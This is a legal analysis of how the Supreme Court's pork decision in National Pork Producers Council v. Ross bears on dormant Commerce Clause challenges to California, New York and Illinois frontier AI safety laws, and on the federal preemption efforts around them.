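# National Pork Producers Council v. Ross and the constitutional limits on state AI laws

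## The pork case, the doctrine behind it and the AI laws it now bears on

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld Proposition 12, a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs. The pork producers estimated that most of the cost of complying would fall on firms in other states. The Court had to decide whether the Constitution lets one state impose such costs on a national market when Congress has passed no law on the subject.

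The same question now arises for artificial intelligence. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI law, which places safety and disclosure duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. Congress has enacted nothing comparable. The developers offer the same models in every state, so one state's law can change what they do everywhere. Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) have argued that the Constitution limits how states may regulate AI. The pork decision is an obstacle to any argument of that kind.

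### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to "regulate Commerce . . . among the several States". This text does not expressly limit the states, but courts have inferred that, because Congress has this power, some state laws that interfere with interstate trade are invalid. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause because it applies even when Congress has not used its power. Its purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023), is to prevent protectionism and preserve a national market. Congress can pass a statute permitting state laws that the courts would strike down, or forbidding ones they would allow.

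A challenger can bring three kinds of claim under the doctrine.

The core of the doctrine is the anti-discrimination rule, which bars a state from favouring its own businesses over those of other states. A court will generally strike down a law that clearly does so, unless the state proves that the law serves a legitimate local purpose and that no neutral rule would achieve that purpose. Baltimore, for example, once charged wharf fees on cargoes from other states but not on those from Maryland.

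Extraterritoriality is the claim that a state law is invalid because it controls conduct outside the state. The Supreme Court has sometimes used this idea against laws that reached transactions entirely outside the state, but it has not settled how to recognise such laws. The usual example is a Connecticut law that required out-of-state beer merchants to affirm that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in neighbouring states.

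The remaining claim, excessive burden, comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under *Pike*, a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike still fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Courts do this weighing, known as *Pike* balancing, only after the challenger shows that the burden is substantial. In *Pike*, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its Arizona cantaloupes inside the state, although the grower could have packed them more efficiently elsewhere.

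### Proposition 12 and the lawsuit

California voters passed Proposition 12 in November 2018 with about 63% of the vote. Among other things, it forbids the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs "confined in a cruel manner" or from their immediate offspring. Confinement is cruel if it prevents a pig from lying down, standing, fully stretching its legs or turning round freely. Ground pork is exempt.

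The ban applies to the sale, so pork sold in Los Angeles has to comply whether the pig was raised in Fresno or in Iowa. Almost all the pork eaten in California comes from outside the state, so firms in other states would bear most of the compliance costs.

Two trade groups, the National Pork Producers Council and the American Farm Bureau Federation, sued Karen Ross, then California's secretary of food and agriculture, soon after the vote. They conceded that Proposition 12 puts the same burdens on Californian pig farmers as on those in other states, and so gave up the strongest claim the doctrine offers. That left them with extraterritoriality and *Pike*. At the Supreme Court, the federal government argued on their side, while the Humane Society and other animal-protection groups joined California in defending the law.

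The district court dismissed the case on the complaint, before trial. The judge took the producers' factual allegations as true and concluded that they still did not amount to a violation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the judge found that the producers had not adequately claimed a substantial burden, and so saw no need to consider the law's benefits. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, affirmed the dismissal, and the Supreme Court did the same on May 11, 2023, by five votes to four.

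The opinions' account of the cost of converting barns or separating supply chains comes from the producers' own allegations, which no court has tested. The justices were deciding what a complaint has to allege, and a challenger who can plead different facts might fare differently. All nine justices rejected the producers' proposed sweeping rule against out-of-state effects, but they split several ways over balancing, and the five who voted to affirm did not all give the same reason for rejecting the *Pike* claim.

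### The three frontier AI laws

California acted first with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual gross revenue above $500 million.

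*California SB 53* (2025) targets catastrophic risk, which it defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

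The company must address such risks mostly by writing and publishing documents. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it secures its models. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and may not retaliate against employees who report dangers.

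The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* shows that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, now has nearly the same scope and core duties as California's SB 53. The New York law also requires a large developer to file a statement of its ownership and contacts with the state's Department of Financial Services before it may operate a frontier model in the state, and to pay a share of the programme's running costs. The department can write further rules, including new reporting requirements.

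New York's law also has a territorial limit. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. SB 53 has no such clause, which is why the Future of Privacy Forum thinks the RAISE Act may be more likely to survive a dormant Commerce Clause challenge. The limit is loose, though, since a model available across the country is presumably available in New York.

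Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which passed the state House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5. It covers only large frontier developers, perhaps a dozen companies by the law firm Akerman's estimate. It adds a new requirement that an independent auditor, with no financial interest in common with the developer, check every year whether the company has complied with the law. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. Trade groups objected that there are no settled standards yet for such audits, but OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

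| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Developers covered | Above 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Same as California | Only those above both thresholds |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours; 24 if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 if there is imminent danger to life |
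| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These are light duties by the standards of most regulated industries. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, observes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices in cursory, general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. Anyone who claims that the law heavily burdens interstate commerce will have to explain that example. Audits could cost considerably more, but Illinois will not require them until 2028.

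### How the RAISE Act changed

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much tougher than the version that takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on condition that lawmakers amend it. She complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced much of the text with language from California's law.

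The most important change was the removal of a ban in the 2025 bill on developers releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The final law has no risk-based ban on release and relies on publication and reporting instead. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The final law also omits a requirement for third-party evaluation that was in the initial version of the bill, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

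The test for who is covered also changed. The bill originally applied to developers with more than $100 million in computing costs, which could have included a young company with plenty of investors' money and hardly any sales. The $500 million revenue threshold now exempts such a company from the heaviest duties, but it would still have to provide the transparency and incident reports if it trained a model above the compute threshold.

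These differences matter for the legal argument because barring a model's release is closer to what California did with pork than requiring a document is. Complaints about the cost to startups are also much weaker against the final text. An objection to the June 2025 bill may not apply to New York's final law.

### Congress, the president and the state laws

Congress could settle the dispute over state AI laws by passing a statute, because a valid federal law can displace, or preempt, state law regardless of the dormant Commerce Clause. It could do the same for pork. In 2026 the House passed a farm bill with a provision that would nullify Proposition 12, and in June the Senate was still reviewing its own draft. The Congressional Research Service cautions, however, that a federal law that directly commands the states, instead of regulating private parties, may conflict with the rule against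 "commandeering" state governments. A statute that sets duties for AI developers and displaces conflicting state rules is probably safer than one that simply orders states to stop legislating.

The first serious attempt in Congress to block state AI laws came close to simply ordering states not to regulate AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on those laws as part of a large budget bill, and in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

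On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". In the same order, he directed the Commerce Department to list problematic state laws and threatened to restrict broadband and other grants to states that have them.

An executive order of this kind instructs federal officials but does not itself displace state law. SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks after Trump signed the order. To stop a state from enforcing its law, the task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. The dormant Commerce Clause is an obvious constitutional ground, which makes Ross relevant to the Justice Department's AI lawyers.

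Little has happened in court so far. In June 2026 the Associated Press reported that the White House had given no indication that it would carry out its threat to sue (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*, 2026). However, the United States did join xAI's suit against Colorado over a 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems, and Colorado repealed the law before it took effect. Akerman doubts that the suit was decisive, because the governor had reservations from the start and the state's retreat from the law was already well under way.

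Meanwhile, bills in Congress have multiplied. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light federal framework that would preempt state AI laws the administration considers cumbersome. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the main trade. The draft would create federal duties on transparency, incident reporting and audits, some of them copied almost word for word from SB 53, and in return would preempt for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Laws of general application would survive, as would some rules on what happens after a model's release. Bullock would accept replacing the three frontier AI laws with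 federal equivalents but thinks a court would probably read the draft as preempting more than those three.

The sponsors then introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23. It would set uniform national standards on the same subjects, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, welcomed its "narrower preemption" in a statement on Capitol Releases. In September, a Senate draft went further on both federal regulation and preemption. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the draft would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

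None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. In the November midterm elections, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January. Smith, Lisa Klaassen and Kate Klonick, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the change, though the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

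## Whether a state law may control conduct in other states

The pork producers' first theory would have invalidated Proposition 12 without requiring the Court to weigh costs and benefits. They argued that the dormant Commerce Clause contains an "almost per se" rule, under which a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce outside the state, even if it treats local and outside firms alike. They said Proposition 12 had that effect because farmers in other states would have to spend heavily to keep selling pork in California. Such a rule would also threaten the frontier AI laws.

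### The three price cases

The producers derived their rule from three Supreme Court decisions, each about a state law on prices. In *Baldwin v. G. A. F. Seelig* (1935), New York guaranteed its own dairy farmers a minimum price and barred milk from other states unless the farmers there had been paid at least as much. In *Brown-Forman Distillers v. New York State Liquor Authority* (1986), New York made distillers affirm every month that they charged no more in New York than elsewhere. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), Connecticut had a similar law for beer, but it applied only to firms that traded across state lines.

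The U.S. Supreme Court read all three as cases about protectionism. New York's milk law worked like a tariff because it kept farmers elsewhere from using richer pasture or lower costs to undercut New Yorkers. The liquor law likewise forced outside distillers to give up any cost advantage over local rivals. Connecticut's law discouraged residents from crossing the border for cheaper beer, which kept their business with local merchants. In 1989 the justices had also worried that neighbouring states would retaliate with identical laws. These cases did not help the pork producers, who had conceded that California was not favouring its own farmers.

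The wording of the old opinions gave the producers a better argument. In *Brown-Forman*, the Court had called it irrelevant that a law addressed only in-state sales if its practical effect was to control prices in other states. *Healy* went further, as the Congressional Research Service's *State Actions to Lower Drug Prices* (2026) explains. The Court wrote that a state may not apply its law to commerce wholly outside its borders, even if that commerce has effects inside them, and that a law controlling such commerce is invalid whether or not the legislature intended that effect. It also told judges to consider what would happen if other states passed similar laws.

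Justice Gorsuch replied for the majority that a judicial opinion is not a statute, and that readers should interpret its phrases in light of the facts of the case. The specific "extraterritorial effect" in the three cases was that the laws deliberately stopped outside firms from competing on price. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Walsh* (2003), the Court had already described the rule of *Baldwin* and *Healy* as applying to laws that tie in-state prices to out-of-state prices. Gorsuch maintained that he was saying nothing new, which is somewhat overstated because the language in *Healy* is plainly broader than the use the Court now allows.

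Gorsuch's argument from consequences is stronger. Many state laws, perhaps most, affect behaviour in other states. Income taxes lead people and companies to move, and environmental rules influence where manufacturers build. He also cited libel, securities, franchise and tort law. A rule against controlling out-of-state behaviour would put all of these laws in doubt, and judges would have no principled way to decide which ones to uphold.

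Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Alito, Kavanaugh and Jackson, dissented over *Pike* but agreed with Justice Gorsuch that the precedents do not support a per se rule against laws with extraterritorial effects. Kavanaugh noted separately that the Court was unanimous in rejecting the claim based on *Healy*. The dissenters thought a law's reach into other states could add to its burden under *Pike*, but a court would still have to weigh that burden against the law's benefits.

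### What the Court left in place

The producers also cited *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), which is more useful to a challenger. An Illinois law let a state official scrutinise tender offers (public bids to buy a company's shares from its shareholders) even when the whole transaction took place in other states. A plurality of the justices concluded that the dormant Commerce Clause forbade this because Illinois was directly regulating transactions wholly outside its borders, among people with no connection to the state.

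In *Ross* the Court distinguished *Edgar* in a footnote and did not overrule it. The Court observed that Proposition 12 covers only products that companies choose to sell in California. It also noted that some scholars doubt *Edgar* was a Commerce Clause case rather than one about the limits of a state's territorial authority. Under either reading, a challenger to an AI law would want to show that the law regulates dealings among out-of-state parties and doesn't merely set conditions for selling in the state.

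Gorsuch accepted that courts must sometimes decide where one state's authority ends. For instance, a state may prosecute someone for acts in another state only if those acts were meant to cause harm inside the prosecuting state and did cause it. This rule gives the AI laws only modest support. They are meant to prevent harm that could happen in any state, but their duties apply long before anyone is hurt.

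Justice Kavanaugh, writing for himself alone, named three other constitutional clauses that might limit laws like Proposition 12. He took no position on whether a challenge under any of them would succeed.

The Import-Export Clause restricts state duties on imports. The Court has long confined it to goods from foreign countries, so a challenger would first have to persuade the justices to abandon that limit. The Privileges and Immunities Clause entitles the citizens of each state to the privileges of citizens in the others, and Kavanaugh thought that regulating production in another state could raise significant questions under it. The Full Faith and Credit Clause requires states to respect one another's laws. Kavanaugh's example of a conflict was the producers' claim that Ohio expressly allows the pig housing that California forbids. An AI developer would need a comparable conflict, which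 is hard to find when the challenged law mainly requires disclosure, unless another state gives developers a right to keep the same information secret.

### The drug-pricing cases

Since *Ross*, several lower courts have had to decide how much of the old doctrine remains, mostly in disputes over drug prices. Minnesota barred manufacturers of generic and off-patent drugs from excessively raising the prices of drugs sold to consumers in the state. The manufacturers who objected were all based outside Minnesota. They sell in bulk to national wholesalers, most of which are also based outside the state, and do not control where the drugs end up. Minnesota conceded that it could penalise a Colorado manufacturer for selling to a New Jersey distributor at too high a price if the drugs later reached Minnesota.

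In *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, held that the law probably violates the dormant Commerce Clause. The judges read *Ross* as preserving the ban on controlling prices in other states. They compared the Colorado sale to the transactions in *Edgar* and required no evidence of discrimination. The ruling only upheld a preliminary injunction, for which the manufacturers had to show they were likely to win. The trial court entered final judgment in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025) that November, after the two sides reached a stipulation.

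The Eighth Circuit followed *Assoc. for Accessible Medicine v. Brian Frosh* (2018), in which the Fourth Circuit struck down a similar Maryland law. The Supreme Court had cited *Frosh* in *Ross* as one of several decisions that read *Baldwin* and *Healy* correctly. The citation gives the manufacturers some support, although the Court was endorsing a narrow reading of those two cases and did not discuss the Maryland law.

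In *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Raoul* (2025), Chief Judge Virginia Kendall of the federal trial court in Chicago reached the opposite conclusion and refused to block a similar Illinois law. According to the Congressional Research Service, she described the law as the inverse of Proposition 12. California regulated sales inside the state because of what had happened on farms elsewhere, while Illinois regulated sales elsewhere because the drugs later went to Illinois. Kendall thought that *Ross* had not settled whether a state may do this. Since the Illinois law did not favour local businesses, she found the challenge unlikely to succeed.

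The manufacturers' appeal to the Seventh Circuit was still pending at the end of August 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) has urged the court to hold that Illinois may not regulate a sale between two out-of-state parties just because the product might be resold in Illinois. A ruling for Illinois would create a conflict between two appeals courts and make Supreme Court review more likely.

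The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has since refused to block Connecticut's cap on generic drug prices while a wholesalers' challenge continues, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Won't Block Connecticut Drug Price Cap*. Connecticut's lawyers had argued in *Healthcare Distribution Alliance v. Boughton* (2026) that the cap does not directly regulate out-of-state transactions. If they are right, a court can uphold the cap without disagreeing with the Eighth Circuit.

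California wants the courts to go further and hold that the dormant Commerce Clause contains no freestanding extraterritoriality doctrine. It made this argument to a federal appeals court in a dispute over its law on "pay-for-delay" deals, which keep cheaper generic drugs off the market (MLex's *California AG asks US appeals court to reverse judgment* (2025) summarises the filing). California would presumably make the same argument to defend SB 53.

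### Whether an online company can keep out of a state

Early state internet laws raised a problem similar to that of state AI laws. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal court struck down a New York law against sending certain pornographic material to minors online. The court assumed that anything posted on the internet is available to every user and that a website cannot block users in a particular state. On those assumptions, New York was regulating websites everywhere. The court held that the law failed both as extraterritorial regulation and under *Pike*.

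Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh argue in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, published in the *Texas Law Review*, that those assumptions are out of date. Companies now routinely work out where their users are, for purposes such as advertising, fraud detection and price discrimination, and can vary the content they show by location. An online business can therefore adapt to local law much as a physical one does. Their argument depends on the state providing a defence for companies that make reasonable efforts to keep forbidden content out.

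Goldsmith and Volokh also read *Ross* as abolishing extraterritoriality as a separate test. The opinion does not go that far, because its footnote on *Edgar* still allows a challenge to a law that directly regulates dealings between out-of-state parties. The Eighth Circuit relied on that footnote.

The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* (2026) applies the geolocation argument to AI. It relies on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring some pornography sites to verify users' ages and acknowledged how much the internet had changed since the 1990s. *Paxton* was a First Amendment case, and the Court did not rule on interstate commerce, but the decision suggests that the justices would not accept the factual assumptions of *Pataki* today. The essay adds that AI companies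 already customise their products for different jurisdictions.

That is true of the service a customer sees but much less true of the underlying model. A company can switch off a chatbot feature for users in Albany, but it is unlikely to train a separate model for them.

### Frazier's argument about training

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, bases his argument on this difference in *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, an essay in The Regulatory Review. Training a frontier model takes months, and a developer cannot divide the process by state. Frazier argues that if New York makes a developer change how it trains, people in every other state get the changed model, though they cannot vote for New York's legislature. AI agents carry out tasks online for their users, and Frazier also worries that conflicting state rules on when an agent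 must identify itself could obstruct its work across the web.

The RAISE Act's sponsor claimed that the bill would protect people throughout the country and the world. Frazier treats this as a tacit admission that New York is regulating beyond its borders. The claim proves less than he suggests, because a state that makes a product safer for its own residents often makes it safer for other people too.

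His point about training is more serious, but the pork producers made much the same point about pigs. Justice Kavanaugh accepted that farmers would find it nearly impossible in practice to separate pigs by where the meat would be sold, but he still joined the other eight justices in rejecting the per se rule. The difficulty of making a separate version for one state may well count as part of the burden under *Pike*, but it does not revive the producers' first theory.

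Frazier is concerned with laws that would make developers change how they train their models. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed fits that description fairly well, because it banned the release of dangerous models. The final version and SB 53 mostly require developers to publish documents and report incidents, which they can do without retraining anything. Frazier concedes that the source of the ban on extraterritorial laws is unsettled and that there is little case law. His argument is strongest when a developer has not chosen to do business in the regulating state at all, and in those cases the wording of each statute becomes important.

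### The territorial wording of the AI laws

The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A developer can therefore avoid it by keeping its model out of the state, just as a pork producer can avoid Proposition 12 by not selling in California. SB 53 has no such limit. It covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a sufficiently large model, so read literally, it would bind a Texas developer with no customers in California. The *Edgar* footnote suggests that this difference could matter.

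A court might solve the problem by reading a territorial limit into the statute, or by blocking enforcement against such a developer and leaving the rest of the law in force. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that both statutes contain severability clauses, which preserve the rest of a statute if a court invalidates part of it. The question hardly arises for a developer whose staff build the model in California, because a state has ordinary authority over people and property in its own territory.

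### Three developers outside the state

Suppose a Texas company above the laws' thresholds sells access to its model directly to businesses in Los Angeles and New York City. Both laws apply to the company, which is in much the same position as an Iowa farmer selling pork in California, so *Ross* all but rules out an extraterritoriality claim.

The developer could still base an argument on one difference. Proposition 12 regulates the pork that enters the state, whereas the AI laws regulate the company. The safety framework must cover catastrophic risks from models that the developer uses internally. Read literally, SB 53 applies this requirement even to a model that never leaves Texas, though New York's territorial clause may exclude such a model. No court has decided whether a state where a company sells one model may regulate what the company does with another model in its home state.

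Suppose the company has no office, staff or sales contracts in either state, but anyone there can use its chatbot through a browser. The text of SB 53 covers the company, and the RAISE Act very probably does too, because the model operates partly in New York. Under *Pataki*, the company could have argued that it had no way to keep New Yorkers out, but now it can block them. If it leaves the service open, it has chosen to enter the market, and *Ross* points to the same result as for direct sales.

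If the company does block access from both states, the RAISE Act should no longer apply, except in difficult cases such as users who disguise their location. SB 53 would still apply on its face, even though the company had done everything it reasonably could to stay out of California. Applying it there would directly test what remains of *Edgar*, and no court has considered such a case.

The hardest case is an open-weight developer. A Colorado company might publish the weights of a model large enough for the laws to cover, and a New Jersey firm might build a service on it and sell that service in New York. The RAISE Act appears to apply to the Colorado company even if it has no customers or revenue in New York, because someone has deployed its model there. SB 53 would apply to the company no matter where the New Jersey firm did business.

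*Ross* helps the state much less here. The Court stressed that companies chose to sell their pork in California, while this developer made no comparable choice about New York. The facts closely resemble the sale from Colorado to New Jersey in the Minnesota case. The four dissenters in *Ross* also objected that Proposition 12 would force farmers to comply even if they did not want to sell in California. They treated this as a reason to find a substantial burden, not as a separate ground for striking down the law.

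The state would answer that the Eighth Circuit's decision concerned prices, as *Baldwin* and *Healy* did, and that a duty to publish a safety framework does not set prices. It could add that a developer who posts weights for anyone to download has offered them to New Yorkers directly, regardless of what the firm in New Jersey does. The developer could refuse downloads from New York, but it could not stop other people from passing copies on, so geolocation is a much less effective way for it to avoid the law than for the chatbot company.

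No court has decided whether publishing a model's weights counts as entering every state where someone later uses them. A developer would have the best claim that it had stayed out of New York's market if it blocked downloads from the state and its licence prohibited use there. It would have more trouble persuading a judge of this if it had encouraged people everywhere to build on its model.

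## How heavy a burden on interstate commerce is too heavy

The pork producers' second theory was that Proposition 12 burdened interstate commerce far more than it benefited California. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church*, they had to show a substantial burden before a court would weigh it against the law's local benefits. The court may then also consider whether the state could have achieved the same benefits with less effect on interstate commerce.

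### The cantaloupe case

The company in *Pike* had spent more than $3 million turning arid land at Parker, Arizona, into farmland. It grew unusually good cantaloupes there but had no packing shed, so it took them 31 miles to its plant in Blythe, California. It shipped them in boxes labeled with the name of its California packer. In 1968 an Arizona official ordered the company to pack the melons before they left the state. The company would have had to build a $200,000 plant it did not need in order to comply.

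The Arizona official objected that excellent Arizona melons were being sold without Arizona's name on them. The state was not protecting shoppers from bad fruit, and California's packing rules were virtually identical. In the opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, the Court assumed that Arizona's interest in having its name on the melons was legitimate but called it "tenuous" and held that it could not justify the order. The nature of the burden mattered more to the justices than its extent. They were particularly suspicious of laws that make a company do work inside the state that it could do more efficiently elsewhere.

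In the part of his *Ross* opinion that a majority joined, Justice Gorsuch treated *Pike* as mainly a way to detect hidden protectionism. This helps to explain why a $200,000 plant was too heavy a burden in 1970 when hundreds of millions of dollars was not in 2023. On his reading, the effects of Arizona's order revealed an effort to shield local packers from competition. That reading fits the 1970 opinion imperfectly, because the Court said there that such a burden was unconstitutional even if the state was not trying to secure local jobs. Gorsuch acknowledged that a few of the Court's cases had struck down laws that seemed genuinely even-handed.

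### Trucks and trains

Most of those cases concerned transport. In *Southern Pacific v. Arizona* (1945), the Court rejected a state limit on the length of trains. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), it rejected an Illinois law requiring a particular kind of mudguard on trucks. The mudguards cost $30 or more per vehicle, or between $4,500 and $45,840 for each of the trucking companies in the case. A truck coming from a state with a different standard also needed two to four hours of work to change its mudguards, which could be very dangerous. The Court later struck down limits on truck length in Wisconsin and Iowa, partly because they slowed deliveries or risked causing more accidents.

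Gorsuch wrote for the majority, "Pigs are not trucks or trains." He suggested that some of the transport laws had really favoured local interests. He also noted that the Court had rarely barred states from regulating a whole field, and had done so only when a lack of national uniformity would impede the flow of goods.

An AI developer would therefore want to show that two states impose incompatible requirements on the same model, like conflicting mudguard rules that a truck cannot meet on a single journey. The three frontier AI laws do not obviously conflict in this way. A company that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.

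Justice Sotomayor pointed out an exception outside transport, *Edgar v. MITE*, in which a majority held that Illinois's takeover law failed the *Pike* test. Because only a plurality in *Edgar* accepted the extraterritoriality argument, the case is stronger authority on burden than on extraterritoriality.

### How the law survived without a majority on either ground

The nine justices in *Ross* divided over both steps of the test. The table is based on the U.S. Supreme Court's record of which justices joined each part of the opinions.

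| Justices | Did the complaint allege a substantial burden? | Could a court weigh it against the benefits? | Result they favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the claim |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes | Dismiss the claim |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Dismiss the claim |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send it back to the Ninth Circuit |
| Total | 4 no, 5 yes | 3 no, 6 yes | 5–4 for dismissal |

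Five justices agreed with the producers that they had adequately alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce, and six agreed that courts could weigh that burden against the law's benefits. The producers lost because a justice had to agree with them on both points to let the claim proceed, and only four did.

Even those four justices did not vote to strike down Proposition 12. Chief Justice Roberts would have sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit to decide whether the complaint plausibly alleged a burden clearly greater than the law's benefits. If the producers had won there, they would still have had to prove their allegations.

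### Whether the producers had alleged a substantial burden

Gorsuch relied on *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978) to argue that the pork producers had not alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Maryland had barred oil producers from running petrol stations in the state. It had no oil producers, so the ban fell entirely on outsiders, some of whom threatened to leave. The Court upheld the law because other companies, including chains from other states, could take over the business. It held that the dormant Commerce Clause protects the interstate market, not particular firms or their preferred "methods of operation".

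Gorsuch thought pig farmers had at least as much choice as Exxon. They could give all their pigs the required space, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. If some left, competitors in other states might replace them, and a group of smaller farms had told the Court they welcomed the opportunity. The producers conceded in their complaint that they could pass on at least some of their costs. Gorsuch saw no constitutional harm in costs that fell on Californian shoppers, because Californians had adopted the law.

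Roberts read the same complaint differently. The producers alleged that farmers would need $290 million to $348 million in additional capital to rebuild pig housing and make up for lost productivity, and that production costs at the farm would rise by 9.2%, or more than $13 a pig. Roberts distinguished these compliance costs from harm to the wider market. Meat from one pig goes to buyers in many states, so the producers said that most farmers would have to comply even if they did not want to sell in California. They also predicted that group housing would spread disease and disrupt established ways of raising pigs.

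Roberts distinguished the case from *Exxon* because the law affected unwilling farmers, while the companies in *Exxon* were already doing business in Maryland and wanted to stay. Justice Kavanaugh added that California buys about 13% of the country's pork, which makes it too large a market for many producers to give up. Gorsuch replied that this reasoning would give states with large markets less power to regulate their own sales than states with small markets. He also warned that Roberts's approach would let an unhappy producer challenge a state's ban on horsemeat, fireworks or plastic bags.

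Gorsuch has the better argument about market size, since a state's powers should not shrink as its population grows. Roberts's point about unwilling farmers is harder to answer. In listing three choices, Gorsuch assumes that a farmer can separate the pork for California or avoid the state, but the producers had alleged that the industry's structure made this impractical. Developers making the same argument would need to show that a state AI law changes what they do for customers elsewhere and that they cannot realistically avoid the state.

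### Whether a court can compare the costs with the benefits

Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought that no court could do the weighing the producers wanted, which meant comparing financial costs with voters' moral objections to cruelty and some disputed health benefits. Quoting Justice Scalia, Gorsuch likened the task to deciding "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". He thought elected representatives should make the choice, and told the producers to take their case to Congress.

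Barrett disagreed about the burden, finding the alleged costs "pervasive" and "burdensome". She would have let the claim proceed if a court could have compared those costs with the law's benefits. But she agreed that judges could not weigh California's interest in keeping inhumane products off its shelves against financial costs without second-guessing the voters' moral judgments.

Roberts answered that judges often have to compare unlike things. They have weighed clean streets against free speech, and a suspect's privacy against society's interest in obtaining evidence by surgery. Sotomayor, joined by Justice Kagan, agreed that courts can generally make such comparisons, though with caution. She voted against the producers only because she thought they had failed to allege a substantial burden on interstate commerce, which they had to do before any weighing could begin.

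Barrett's objection may not protect a law whose benefits are easier to measure. The frontier AI laws are meant to prevent deaths and large financial losses, and the Court weighed safety against cost in the truck cases. A judge would still struggle to estimate how many disasters a published safety framework prevents. But if Barrett thought the comparison possible, she might let a challenge to an AI law proceed even though she rejected the challenge to the pork law. That would not mean the developer was likely to win, because the state would be defending the law with a stronger interest than moral disapproval.

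### What lower courts can take from the decision

Five justices joined the part of Gorsuch's opinion that treats hidden discrimination as central to *Pike*. That part binds lower courts, as does his closing call for "extreme caution" before judges strike down an even-handed law. The same majority did not rule out claims based on burden alone.

The reasons for rejecting the producers' own claim are harder to turn into a rule. When no single rationale has a majority, lower courts usually follow the narrowest ground that supports the result, under *Marks v. United States* (1977). *Ross* had two grounds, and neither is a narrower version of the other. Kavanaugh thought the four-justice passage on substantial burden was controlling. Gorsuch insisted that the result depended equally on that passage and on the three-justice passage about weighing a law's burdens against its benefits.

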